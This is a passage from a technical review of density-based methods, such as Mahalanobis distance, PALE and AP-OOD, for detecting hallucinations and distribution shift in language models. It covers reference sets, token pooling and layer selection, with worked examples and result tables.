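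The researchers then scored between 409 and 2,000 new answers per dataset and measured PRR. They graded answer quality by accuracy on GSM8k and MMLU and by AlignScore on the other datasets, adding ROUGE-L for the summaries and medical answers. For the relative version of the score, they fitted the background Gaussian to all tokens the model generated for a general set of prompts, without checking whether the answers were correct.

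Filtering consistently improved the token-level scores without changing their formula. The gain was largest on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, where PRR rose substantially, by 0.2 to 0.3.

A one-dimensional example shows why wrong answers in the reference set can make detection so much worse. Suppose correct answers have a mean of 0, wrong answers have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a large reference set, MD detects wrong answers with the following AUROC.

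| Wrong answers in the reference set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.12 |

When half the reference answers are wrong, the mean lies midway between the correct and wrong answers, and the distance cannot separate them. When most are wrong, the detector flags the correct answers as unusual. Filtering should therefore matter most on tasks where the model often fails, and little where nearly every answer is correct.

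Vazhentsev and colleagues varied the AlignScore threshold for passing and found little effect on most datasets, but a threshold of 0.3 worked clearly better than the other values on MedQUAD. They explain that 0.1 lets in wrong answers, while 0.8 excludes some correct ones. Both scores in this test also use the sequence probability, which does not depend on the reference set, so the distance alone might be more sensitive to the threshold.

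On several datasets, AlignScore both selects the reference answers and grades the new ones. If it gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, the Gaussian will too, and this agreement will raise the detector's measured performance. The ROUGE-L results on MedQUAD are less susceptible to this problem.

### One Gaussian for truth and one for hallucination

Filtering a reference set discards the wrong answers. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a second Gaussian to hallucinated answers. Its method, PALE, also doesn't require grading the tested model's answers, because another language model writes the examples.

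1. For each question, a model such as Claude receives one prompt asking for a truthful answer and another asking for a hallucinated answer. A further prompt selects the best candidates.
2. The tested model processes each question together with its answer, and the detector records one vector per pair.
3. The detector fits one Gaussian to the truthful vectors and one to the hallucinated vectors, keeping only the five directions of greatest variance in each.
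4. A new answer gets the difference between its two distances:

$$\delta(z) = \mathrm{MD}_{\text{hal}}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_{\text{true}}(z)$$

$\delta$ is high when an answer is close to the truthful examples and far from the hallucinated ones, so high values indicate truth. The paper's text instead links high values to hallucination. The negated score, $-\delta$, is an RMD with hallucinated answers as the background.

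Li and colleagues tested PALE on four sets of questions and compared it with eleven other detectors. They counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 0.5 on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, when compared with the reference answer. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of the eleven in the last column.

| Model | Questions | PALE | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Best other detector |
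|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TruthfulQA | 73.2% | 57.6% | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 80.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama | CoQA | 57.9% | 69.8% | 63.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama | TyDi QA-GP | 85.3% | 78.5% | 73.9% | 78.5% |
| OPT | TruthfulQA | 74.2% | 59.2% | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| OPT | TriviaQA | 74.3% | 69.7% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| OPT | CoQA | 78.6% | 70.4% | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| OPT | TyDi QA-GP | 81.5% | 63.9% | 52.1% | 75.0% |
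| Qwen 2.5 | TruthfulQA | 83.7% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | TriviaQA | 78.3% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | CoQA | 79.0% | 53.5% | 63.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | TyDi QA-GP | 72.8% | 54.3% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

PALE comes first in ten of the twelve tests, and both exceptions involve Llama. On TruthfulQA, asking the model to evaluate its own answer works better, and on CoQA six of the eleven detectors beat PALE, including perplexity. The paper calls this model Llama 3.1 7B, a size that doesn't exist in the 3.1 family, and cites the report on Llama 2, which does come in that size. The Llama results are therefore hard to compare with those of other studies on Llama.

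Li and colleagues also fitted PALE to only truthful or only hallucinated examples on TruthfulQA. Using both kinds improved the average AUROC by 11.7% over truthful examples alone and by 39.0% over hallucinated examples alone. If these are relative gains on the 73.2% in the table, truthful examples alone reach about 66% and hallucinated examples alone about 53%, close to chance. If they are percentage points, hallucinated examples alone do worse than chance. Either way, the Gaussian fitted to truthful examples contributes more to detection than the one fitted to hallucinated examples. Perhaps wrong answers vary more than right ones, so a new error may not resemble earlier errors.

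The examples have a weakness that AUROC cannot detect. Claude writes its hallucinations on request, whereas the tested model makes its errors while trying to answer correctly. Deliberate falsehoods could have a distinctive style, such as stating implausible names very plainly, and the second Gaussian would then partly describe that style. Li and colleagues found that changing the writing model or the prompt wording made little difference, but every version they tried produced falsehoods on request. A direct test would replace the requested hallucinations with the tested model's own graded errors.

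### From novelty to resemblance

A Gaussian fitted to all of a model's answers measures how novel an answer is. If the reference set is filtered by correctness labels, the score instead measures how closely an answer resembles past answers that passed a check. Suppose a model often answers questions about capitals with the country's largest city, as in the Sydney example. These answers look normal against an unfiltered reference set because they are common in it. Filtering removes them, so a new one can look unusual if its hidden states differ from those of correct answers. The labels thus give the detector indirect information about the model's typical errors.

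This makes the score more useful for detecting hallucination but harder to interpret as a warning of distribution shift. A high value could mean that the answer resembles known errors, or that the question is of a kind the reference set doesn't cover. The operator might reject the answer in the first case and collect more reference texts in the second. A system that needs both kinds of warning could use one Gaussian fitted to unfiltered inputs and another fitted to filtered outputs.

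Labels also change which comparisons are fair. Perplexity and semantic entropy need no graded answers, so a filtered density score has an advantage over them that comes from the labeled data rather than the density. A fairer comparison is with a classifier trained on the same labels. PALE is close to such a classifier because, like RMD, it is related to logistic regression. Li and colleagues found that PALE did better than a directly trained classifier on all four datasets with Llama. They argue that such classifiers overfit on this kind of data. PALE may avoid this because it uses only five directions per Gaussian.

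The labels can bias the reference set. For example, an exact-match check accepts "Paris" but rejects "It's Paris", so the reference answers are short as well as correct. A correct answer written as a full sentence may then look unusual.

### Topic, format and length

Answers to different questions differ in many ways besides truth, and the hidden states reflect all of them. Suppose a model answers 90% of biology questions and 30% of law questions correctly, and the test contains equally many of each. Most reference answers that pass the check will be about biology. A score that depended only on the topic, with the same high value for every law answer, would detect wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81. Its AUROC within each subject would be 0.5, so a lawyer could not use it to decide which legal answers to trust. A study can expose this problem by reporting the AUROC separately for each topic.

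PALE is better protected against this confound because each question has both a truthful and a hallucinated answer. The two Gaussians therefore cover the same topics, and much of what they share should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Li and colleagues tested this with Llama by applying Gaussians fitted to TruthfulQA to other datasets. They reached 81.2% on TyDi QA-GP, compared with 85.3% for Gaussians fitted to TyDi QA-GP itself, but results on CoQA were near chance.

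*LPDS* (2026), a study of how well models cope with harder variations of the same reasoning problem, controls topic more tightly by fitting a separate Gaussian for each problem. The reference set is the model's correct responses to up to 200 variations of the problem. Topic and format hardly vary within such a set, so an unusual response is more likely to reflect a difference in the reasoning. If the model solves no variation, the method can use another model's responses or worked solutions. The method is hard to apply in a chat service, which rarely has 200 variations of a user's question.

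A detector can also use the prompt as the reference, as in the earlier comparison between the token vectors of a prompt and those of its response. This controls for topic without a separate collection of texts. However, it is unclear whether a large or a small distance signals an error. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) treats a large distance between prompt and response as a sign of hallucination, whereas Oblovatny and colleagues found that hallucinated answers lay closer to the prompt. Both methods choose their attention heads using training data, so they still need examples.

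The format of the reference texts matters because the same knowledge can appear in very different forms. MMLU answers have at most three tokens, while GSM8k solutions can run to 256. A Gaussian fitted to MMLU's answer letters would assign low density to a written explanation whether or not it was correct. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each task avoids this, but the operator must then know which task each new prompt belongs to, and users of a chat model do not label their prompts.

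Length can distort a score even when topic and format stay the same. Suppose the detector averages the token vectors, and treat the tokens as independent. The variance of an average over $T$ tokens is proportional to $1/T$. If all reference answers have 20 tokens, a normal answer of $T$ tokens has an expected MD of

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MD}] = \frac{20}{T}\,d$$

For $d = 512$, that gives 2,048 for an answer of 5 tokens, 512 for 20 tokens and 128 for 80 tokens. The detector would flag nearly every short answer and accept nearly every long one. The effect should be weaker in practice because the tokens in a real answer are related. An operator can check for it by comparing the scores of short and long answers known to be correct.

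### How much data a reference set needs

The approaches differ in how many texts they use and in what those texts cost to obtain.

| Study | Reference texts | Grading needed | Amount used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Training inputs and human-written outputs | None | 10,000 articles or 100,000 sentence pairs |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | The model's own correct answers | Every training answer | 408 to 5,000 answers per dataset before filtering |
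| Li and colleagues | Truthful and hallucinated answers by another model | None by people | About 610 to 7,500 questions per dataset |
| *LPDS* | The model's own correct answers to one problem | Every training answer | Up to 200 answers per problem |

Fitting to tokens gets more vectors from a small collection. The 408 TruthfulQA answers, at up to 128 tokens each, can supply about 52,000 vectors, which is plenty for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, 5,000 answers yield at most 15,000 vectors before the check removes any. But tokens from one answer share a topic and a style, so they carry less information than the same number of tokens from separate answers.

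Vazhentsev and colleagues also need graded answers to train a regression that combines the scores from different layers. They split the training questions into two parts, fit the Gaussians on one and train the regression on the other, because overfitting makes the distances too small for the questions used to fit the Gaussians. They then refit the Gaussians on all the questions.

They then varied the number of training examples from 100 to 5,000 (up to 408 for TruthfulQA). The largest sets gave the best results on every dataset, but 200 to 500 examples did only slightly worse except on SAMSum and MedQUAD. On MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU, fewer than 200 were enough to clearly beat the sequence probability. They describe these in the appendix as the sizes used to train the regression, so it is unclear whether the Gaussians used equally few examples. If the Gaussians did, 100 MMLU answers would have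 given at most 300 vectors, and the covariance matrix would have been singular.

A company with one well-defined task can afford to grade a few hundred answers. Spread over everything people ask a chat model, the same number would leave most topics with no examples, and detectors trained on graded answers lose accuracy on tasks absent from their training data.

### Refitting after a model update

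A fitted Gaussian is valid only for the model version it was fitted on. Further training changes the hidden states of all texts, including normal ones, and even small changes can raise MD a lot. If the variance in some direction is 0.01 and an update shifts all vectors by 0.5 along it, the squared distance grows by 0.25/0.01 = 25 on average. A hundred such directions add 2,500, and every answer exceeds the old cut-off. The ranking of answers can also get worse, because the shift moves some vectors closer to the old mean and others farther away.

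How much work refitting takes depends on where the reference texts come from. Human-written outputs and PALE's examples don't depend on the tested model, so the operator can run the same texts through the new version and record new vectors. A filtered reference set contains the old model's answers, and the new version may answer differently, so the operator has to generate and grade answers again before fitting. A new system prompt (the instructions before a user's message) can also change the hidden states, because later tokens attend to it. The operator should then at least check the cut-off on fresh normal answers, even though the model's weights are the same.

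## Which tokens to score and how to pool them

Every token of a prompt and its answer has its own hidden states, but an operator usually wants one score per answer. The detector can compute that score from a single token or by combining many, and this choice determines what information the score can reflect and how early it is available.

### What each position can draw on

In the earlier example, the model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A decoder-only model picks each token using the hidden state of the token before it. It picks "Sydney" from the state of "is" and computes a state for "Sydney" only in the next step, when it picks the full stop. The options below differ because tokens can't attend to later ones, so each state depends only on its own token and those before it.

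| Scored tokens | Text they can draw on | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The prompt | Before the answer begins |
| First answer token | The prompt and one answer token | One step later |
| Last answer token | The prompt and the whole answer | After the answer |
| All answer tokens | For each token, the prompt and the answer so far | One score per step, the average after the answer |
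| Tokens of one claim | The prompt, the answer before the claim, and the claim so far | Once the claim is complete |

A score on the last prompt token can be used to stop a request before the model writes anything, but it is the same whether the model then writes "Canberra" or "Sydney". *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trains small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states. It separates this setting from one that uses the second-last token of the completed answer. The last token is often a marker that ends the answer, and generation stops without processing it. In the Sydney reply, the token before the marker is the full stop, which can attend to the whole sentence.

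A detector can also run during generation. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) outlines a monitor that applies a probe before the model outputs each token. A density-based detector could run at the same point and score the state of "is" before "Sydney" appears, but it would need one more step to score the state of "Sydney" itself.

Some earlier studies recommend using only the first or last answer token. In a 2025 study of Llama and Gemma, Vazhentsev and colleagues doubt that either is always informative, because the important tokens vary with the task. The first token may be the answer letter in a multiple-choice exam, but in the Sydney reply it is "The". Li and colleagues are unclear about how PALE pools tokens. Their formula averages the token vectors, but their experimental settings specify the last token, so we can't tell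 from PALE's results which works better.

A single score is of little use for a long answer that mixes true and false claims. A claim-level score uses only the tokens that express one claim, after a separate step has matched claims to tokens. Vashurin and colleagues point out that sampling-based detectors cannot do this, because other sampled answers may omit the claim. In a fact-checking test on Mistral 7B, Vazhentsev and colleagues used token-level RMD and a regression over layers to detect nonfactual claims with an AUROC of 64.7%, compared with 62.0% for the probability of the claim's tokens. A more elaborate likelihood score, which checks whether the model's alternative words would change the claim's meaning, reached 71.6%.

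### Averaging the vectors or averaging the scores

Suppose an answer has token vectors $z_1, \dots, z_T$ with average $\bar z$. Mean pooling computes one distance, $\mathrm{MD}(\bar z)$. Token-level scoring computes a distance for every token and then averages the distances. If both methods use the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the results are related by

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{MD}(z_t) = \mathrm{MD}(\bar z) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(z_t-\bar z)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z_t-\bar z)$$

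The last term measures how widely the tokens scatter around their own average. Mean pooling discards it.

In practice, the two methods use different Gaussians, one fitted to averaged vectors and the other to individual tokens. Averages vary less than tokens, so their Gaussian is narrower and the MD computed from it is more sensitive to a shift shared by all tokens. For an answer of 25 independent tokens with 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is 32 for the MD of the average and 6.4 for the average of the token MDs. The table shows how two changes affect each score.

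| Change to the answer | MD of the average | Average of the token MDs |
|---|---|---|
| Every token moves 2 standard deviations in one direction | +100, or 3.1 standard deviations | +4, or 0.6 |
| One token moves 20 standard deviations | +16, or 0.5 | +16, or 2.5 |

Mean pooling is five times as sensitive as token-level scoring to the shared shift, but a fifth as sensitive to the isolated one. The factor would differ for real tokens, which are not independent, but neither method is better for every kind of change.

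### Pairs of tokens with the same average

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the weakness of mean pooling with texts of two tokens, each represented by a point in two dimensions. In a normal text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an abnormal text, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The tokens vary around these positions with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each axis. Both kinds of text average to a point near the origin, so no score on the average can separate them.

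A single Gaussian fitted to all the normal tokens also has its mean at the origin, but its covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 1\\ 1 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance is 2.01 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and only 0.01 along the diagonal through (−1, 1). The abnormal tokens are therefore very unusual, though no farther from the mean than the normal ones. A detector that keeps only each coordinate's variance and ignores the correlation loses this information. The table gives the expected scores and adds a text with both tokens near (1, 1).

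| Text | MD of the average | Token MDs, full covariance | Token MDs, variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 201 | 2 |
| Both near (1, 1) | 402 | 2 | 2 |

Shrinkage with $\alpha$ = 0.1 lowers the score from 201 to about 18, which is still easy to detect. But the Gaussian would miss the abnormal pair if other normal texts had tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), because the variance would then be equal in every direction.

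The last row shows a weakness of token-level scoring. Each token is normal, and only the combination is unusual. A score computed from one vector at a time can detect this only if the hidden states reflect the combination. This is possible in a real model because attention adds information about earlier tokens to each token's state.

### Token-level scores on Llama and Gemma

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For layer $l$, with reference mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$, their token-level score is

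$$U_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_l(z_t)-\mu_l\right)^T\Sigma_l^{-1}\left(h_l(z_t)-\mu_l\right)$$

where $h_l(z_t)$ is the hidden state of answer token $t$ at that layer. The relative version subtracts the corresponding background distance.

On most of the eleven datasets, MD, RMD and robust density estimation on averaged vectors had a PRR near or below zero, so they were no better than random rejection. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but they did not beat the sequence likelihood there. Token-level MD outperformed MD on averaged vectors on every dataset except SAMSum, where all the density scores performed similarly.

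Pooling may not explain the whole difference. The main token-level scores used a reference set filtered for correct answers, whereas Vazhentsev and colleagues describe no such filter for the averaged vectors. The token-level Gaussians were also fitted to far more data. On XSum, 2,000 summaries of up to 56 tokens give at most 112,000 token vectors but only 2,000 averages, which is too few for an invertible covariance matrix in Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

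The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues is further evidence that averaging is not the only problem. They grouped the answers of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B by length. On answers of one or two characters, MD had a PRR of only 0.12, compared with 0.71 for perplexity. These answers have so few tokens that averaging over them should lose little information. A poor covariance estimate is a plausible cause of the low score, because the density methods again had only 1,000 training examples per dataset.

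Vazhentsev and colleagues report that RMD consistently outperformed MD when a regression combined the layers, but their results support this only for Llama, not for Gemma. The table gives PRR, based on accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU and on AlignScore for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Llama, MD | Llama, RMD | Gemma, MD | Gemma, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.062 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.239 |
| SAMSum | 0.232 | 0.282 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
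| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.030 | −0.004 | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| PubMedQA | 0.183 | 0.213 | 0.076 | 0.299 |
| MedQUAD | 0.552 | 0.559 | −0.027 | 0.479 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.230 | 0.251 | 0.294 | 0.293 |
| CoQA | 0.310 | 0.324 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| SciQ | 0.385 | 0.542 | 0.572 | 0.588 |
| TriviaQA | 0.293 | 0.394 | 0.571 | 0.450 |
| GSM8k | 0.587 | 0.606 | 0.682 | 0.550 |
| MMLU | 0.623 | 0.504 | 0.657 | 0.537 |

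RMD does better than plain MD on nine of the eleven datasets with Llama but on only four with Gemma. Its largest gain is on Gemma's MedQUAD answers, where MD is useless.

### Attention pooling in AP-OOD

AP-OOD, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, lets the detector learn which tokens matter. It generalizes MD on averaged vectors in four steps.

1. Write MD as a sum over the eigenvectors $v_j$ of the covariance matrix, as before. With $\lambda_j$ for the variance along $v_j$ and $w_j = v_j/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, the sum is

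$$\mathrm{MD}(\bar z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(w_j^T\bar z - w_j^T\mu\right)^2$$

2. Replace the plain average with a weighted one that differs for each direction:

$$p_j = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{jt}\,w_j^T z_t, \qquad a_{jt} = \frac{\exp(\beta\,w_j^T z_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp(\beta\,w_j^T z_s)}$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how unequal the weights are. At $\beta = 0$, every token has equal weight. As $\beta$ grows, $p_j$ approaches the largest value of $w_j^T z_t$ among the tokens.

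3. Pool the tokens of all the reference texts in the same way, as if they formed one long text. This gives a reference value $m_j$ for each direction.

4. Add up the squared differences over $M$ directions, which need not equal the number of dimensions:

$$D^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}(p_j-m_j)^2$$

With $\beta = 0$, $M = d$ and texts of equal length, $D^2$ can reproduce MD exactly.

The pairs of tokens show what the weights do. With $w = (1, 1)$, $\beta = 1$ and no noise, the tokens of a normal pair have projections $w^T z_t$ of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled value is 1.93, the same as the reference value. Both tokens of an abnormal pair have a projection of 0, so their pooled value is 0 and $D^2$ is 3.72. With $\beta = 0$, both pairs would pool to 0. Hofmann and colleagues trained one direction on normal pairs alone and separated normal from abnormal pairs perfectly. For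 this low-dimensional example, they based the weights on squared distances instead of the products $w^T z_t$.

AP-OOD learns the directions by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$$

over $N$ reference texts, while the language model stays frozen. The first term makes normal texts score low. On its own, it would shrink every $w_j$ to zero, and the logarithm prevents this. The loss also sets a sensible scale. With $\beta = 0$, a direction of length $c$ along which the averages have variance $\lambda$ costs $c^2\lambda - \log c^2$. This is lowest at $c = 1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, the same scaling as in MD. The full method also allows several query vectors per direction.

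If an operator has examples of foreign text, AP-OOD can use them in training by treating $\exp(-D^2)$ as the probability that a text is familiar. The loss for a foreign text is $-\log(1-\exp(-D^2))$, which is 2.35 at $D^2 = 0.1$ and 0.05 at $D^2 = 3$, so training pushes foreign texts away from the reference values. A weight controls how much the foreign texts count.

### How much attention pooling gained

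The following results come from training without foreign examples. The table gives the FPR95, the share of shifted texts accepted as familiar, averaged over the shifted datasets. The last row covers Pythia-160M, the small decoder-only model.

| Setting | MD of the average | Best other method | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, input | 39.69% | 27.84% (Deep SVDD) | 4.67% |
| Summarization, output | 41.51% | 32.33% (Deep SVDD) | 16.26% |
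| Translation, input | 80.49% | 80.27% (nearest neighbour) | 75.25% |
| Translation, output | 84.28% | 77.08% (perplexity) | 70.37% |
| Pythia-160M, input | 76.09% | 59.25% (perplexity) | 55.81% |

AP-OOD's gain on the XSum summarizer's inputs is largest for CNN/Daily Mail articles, where it lowers the FPR95 from 92.16% with MD to 12.88%. AP-OOD also improves detection on translation, but the gain has little practical value because the detector still accepts about 70% of shifted texts.

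Text length may explain part of this difference, since averaging loses less information over a sentence than over an article. But XSum summaries are about as short as the sentences, and AP-OOD still halved the error on them. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity is a stronger baseline in translation because the source sentence leaves fewer valid outputs, which makes a low probability more informative. This does not explain why AP-OOD itself does so much worse in translation.

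Varying $\beta$ shows that the unequal weights matter. The table gives the average FPR95 on the summarizer, whose hidden states have 1,024 dimensions.

| $\beta$ | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.64% | 59.52% |
| 0.03 | 25.42% | 53.87% |
| 0.25 | 3.96% | 33.68% |
| 0.5 | 5.91% | 16.55% |
| 1 | 10.94% | 18.55% |
| 2 | 18.16% | 18.34% |

At $\beta = 0$, AP-OOD does worse than ordinary MD. One likely reason is that this version had only 256 directions. Another is that, with equal weights, the loss draws every direction towards the one with the least variance.

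AP-OOD relied on foreign text even when it was trained without foreign examples, because Hofmann and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of directions by testing on a held-out part of the web collection. An operator without such texts would have to guess these settings, and the results above suggest that a poor guess can make the error on inputs several times larger.

Training on foreign examples lowered the FPR95 further. With 10,000 web texts, it fell to 0.11% on summarizer inputs, compared with 0.67% for Deep SAD. With 100,000 web sentences, it fell to 49.40% on translator inputs, compared with 54.96% for Deep SAD.

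In the Pythia test, the only one on a decoder-only model, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 86.67%, compared with 77.59% for perplexity and 67.81% for MD. But on company reports it accepted 91.47% of the shifted texts, more than either of the others. The Pythia model has only 160 million parameters, compared with eight billion in Llama 3.1 8B, and the test scored only inputs, so it did not measure how well AP-OOD detects false answers.

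Hofmann and colleagues did not compare AP-OOD with a plain average of token-level MDs, which also solves their two-token example when the covariance is full, so it is unknown how much of the gain requires attention pooling. When they inspected the attention weights on shifted summaries, they found it hard to attribute the shift to one token or a few. Shifts confined to isolated tokens may therefore be less common in practice than the general argument against averaging suggests.

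### Length, punctuation and the first token

The average of the token scores has an expected value of $d$ for a normal answer of any length, whereas the expected MD of an averaged vector falls as the answer grows. But the average score still varies more for short answers. With 512 dimensions and independent tokens, a cut-off of 530 would flag about 10% of normal five-token answers and almost no normal 80-token answers. An operator can correct for this by setting separate cut-offs for short and long answers.

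In long answers, averaging dilutes errors instead. The isolated token from the earlier example raised the average of a 25-token answer by 2.5 standard deviations, but it would raise the average of a 200-token answer by only 0.9. Vazhentsev and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens on GSM8k and at 128 or fewer on every other dataset, so their results provide little evidence about long chat replies.

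Using the highest token score would avoid the dilution, but the maximum grows with length even for normal text, from roughly 550 for five tokens to 590 for 80. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) summarizes an answer's hidden states by their peak values, quantiles and differences between layers, then trains a classifier on a compressed version of this summary. This gives answers of any length the same number of features, but the classifier needs labelled answers.

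A plain average gives punctuation and words such as "the" as much weight as names and dates. In the Sydney reply, every token except "Sydney" could also appear in the correct answer. Kang and colleagues describe a 2023 method that gives informative tokens more weight when it combines token-level uncertainties. The evidence for such weighting is mixed. In the benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues, TokenSAR, which weights token probabilities by their relevance to the meaning, had a PRR within 0.01 of perplexity's in every length group. Both are likelihood scores, and density scores might benefit more from weighting. Dropping punctuation could also do harm, because the hidden state at a full stop can draw on the whole sentence before it.

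The first token of the prompt may distort mean pooling because, in some decoder-only models, its hidden state has a much larger norm than those of other tokens. It can attend only to itself, so its state is identical in every text that begins with the same token. Suppose one of its coordinates is 1,000 and that coordinate is near 0 for all other tokens. The average is then about 10 in a text of 100 tokens and 5 in a text of 200, so the detector would partly measure text length. Neither Vazhentsev and colleagues nor Hofmann and colleagues report a test that isolates this effect. A detector that pools only answer tokens avoids it, and one that scores prompts can leave out the first token.

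## Which layers to score and how to combine them

Llama 3.1 8B computes 32 hidden states for every token, one per layer, and a density score can use any of them. The encoder-decoder studies mostly used the last layer. In decoder-only models, the middle layers have usually worked better. The best layer varies, so several methods combine all the layers or measure how the hidden states change between them.

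### From the first layer to the last

Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. An early hidden state is therefore still close to the token's input embedding, while later ones contain more information from the context. The model computes next-token probabilities directly from the last hidden state, so training shapes that state to separate likely next tokens from unlikely ones.

This could make the last layer a poor place to look for errors. In the Sydney reply, the token after the full stop marks the end of the answer, and it would be the same if the city were Canberra. The last-layer states at the two full stops must lead to the same prediction, so they could be very similar. Training constrains the middle layers less directly, so the states there might still differ. At the word "is", the last-layer state depends heavily on the name that comes next, so a correct but rare name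 could look unusual.

The last layer is similarly weak in text classifiers, although they don't predict next tokens. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) covers four classifiers and more than 186 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. The last layer was rarely the best for detecting shift, and which layer was best depended on the shifted dataset.

### Layer curves on Llama and Gemma

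Vazhentsev and colleagues computed each density score separately at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and plotted the PRR. The PRR of token-level MD usually peaked in the middle layers, but on Gemma the last layer worked best for SAMSum and MMLU. On Llama both datasets followed the usual pattern, so the task alone cannot explain the exceptions.

Scores on averaged vectors usually did best in the last layer. But they were mostly no better than random rejection, so this peak is weak evidence of where the model represents errors. It does show that the choice of layer in earlier studies was not the only reason these scores failed.

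### Choosing a layer with hindsight

A study that tests every layer and reports the best one overstates how well the detector works. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.60 and the test contains 200 correct and 200 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.66. Real layers give similar scores to the same answers, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.9, the highest would still average about 0.62.

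For distribution shift, choosing the layer in hindsight has another advantage, because the best layer depends on the shifted texts, which an operator doesn't know in advance. A layer that detects foreign languages well might miss a change of topic.

In a fair test, the evaluator chooses the layer on separate data and then evaluates only that layer on the test set. Layer curves still show where the information tends to be, but an operator should not expect the performance at the peak.

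### Combining layers without labels

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to treat a text's scores at all layers as a new vector. The 2023 classifier study fits an anomaly detector to the reference texts' vectors, without using any shifted texts. The detector can be a second Mahalanobis distance or an isolation forest, which rates a vector as more anomalous when fewer random cuts separate it from the rest. Simpler methods take the average, median or minimum score across layers.

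Suppose the scores at two layers have a correlation of 0.9, and we rescale each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One text scores 1.5 at both layers, and another scores 1.5 at one layer and −1.5 at the other. Their averages are 1.5 and 0, so the second text looks more normal if we average the scores. A second MD gives 2.4 for the first text and 45 for the second, because the scores at the two layers rarely differ so much. However, a text that scores −1.5 at both layers also gets 2.4, although low scores at every layer should mean that it is normal.

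The best of these combinations did about as well as the layer chosen with hindsight. The classifier detectors compute a combined score for each class and keep the lowest. Text generators have no classes, so the result may not hold for them.

### A regression over the layers

Vazhentsev and colleagues instead use graded answers to learn how much weight each layer should get. The procedure has six steps.

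1. Split the training questions into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a Gaussian at each layer to the tokens of the correct answers. The relative version also fits a background Gaussian at each layer.
3. For each answer in the second part, compute the token-level score at every layer. An answer from a model with $L$ layers now has $L$ scores, $U_1, \dots, U_L$.
4. Reduce these scores to their ten leading principal components, $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$.
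5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the negative of the answer's quality from the components:

$$\hat U = b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{10} b_k c_k$$

6. Refit the Gaussians on all the training questions and keep the regression.

The components are weighted sums of the layer scores, so $\hat U$ is too. Some layers can get negative weights, in which case an unusual hidden state at that layer lowers the predicted uncertainty.

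The split prevents serious leakage, because the tokens used to fit a Gaussian get lower distances than new ones. Suppose the hidden states carry no information about correctness, and the Gaussian at one layer is fitted to 20,000 independent tokens with 4,096 dimensions. Without the split, correct answers, whose tokens were used in the fit, would score about 4,096 and wrong ones about 5,152. The regression would learn to rely on this difference, but on new questions every answer would score about 5,152.

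The final refit uses 40,000 tokens instead of 20,000, which lowers the expected MD of a new token by 11%, to about 4,564. If the distances shrink by the same factor at every layer, the regression on MD alone still ranks the answers in the same order. Because the distances change, an operator should set the cut-off after the refit.

The reduction to ten components deals with correlated scores. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar distances. If two layer scores have a correlation of 0.99, the standard errors of their regression weights are about seven times as large as they would be with uncorrelated scores. The regression might assign weights of 30 and −29 when 0.5 and 0.5 would work better on new answers. After rescaling, the sum of the two scores accounts for 99.5% of their variance and the difference for 0.5%. Keeping only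 the leading component, the sum, prevents such extreme opposite weights but also discards anything useful in the difference.

On Llama, ten or twenty components gave the best results for most datasets. Two components were slightly better for CNN/Daily Mail and TruthfulQA, and results hardly changed above five. Choosing ten with hindsight could therefore have improved the reported results only a little. But the researchers tested this only in versions that also used the sequence probability, which doesn't depend on the number of components and so may have hidden some of the effect of changing that number.

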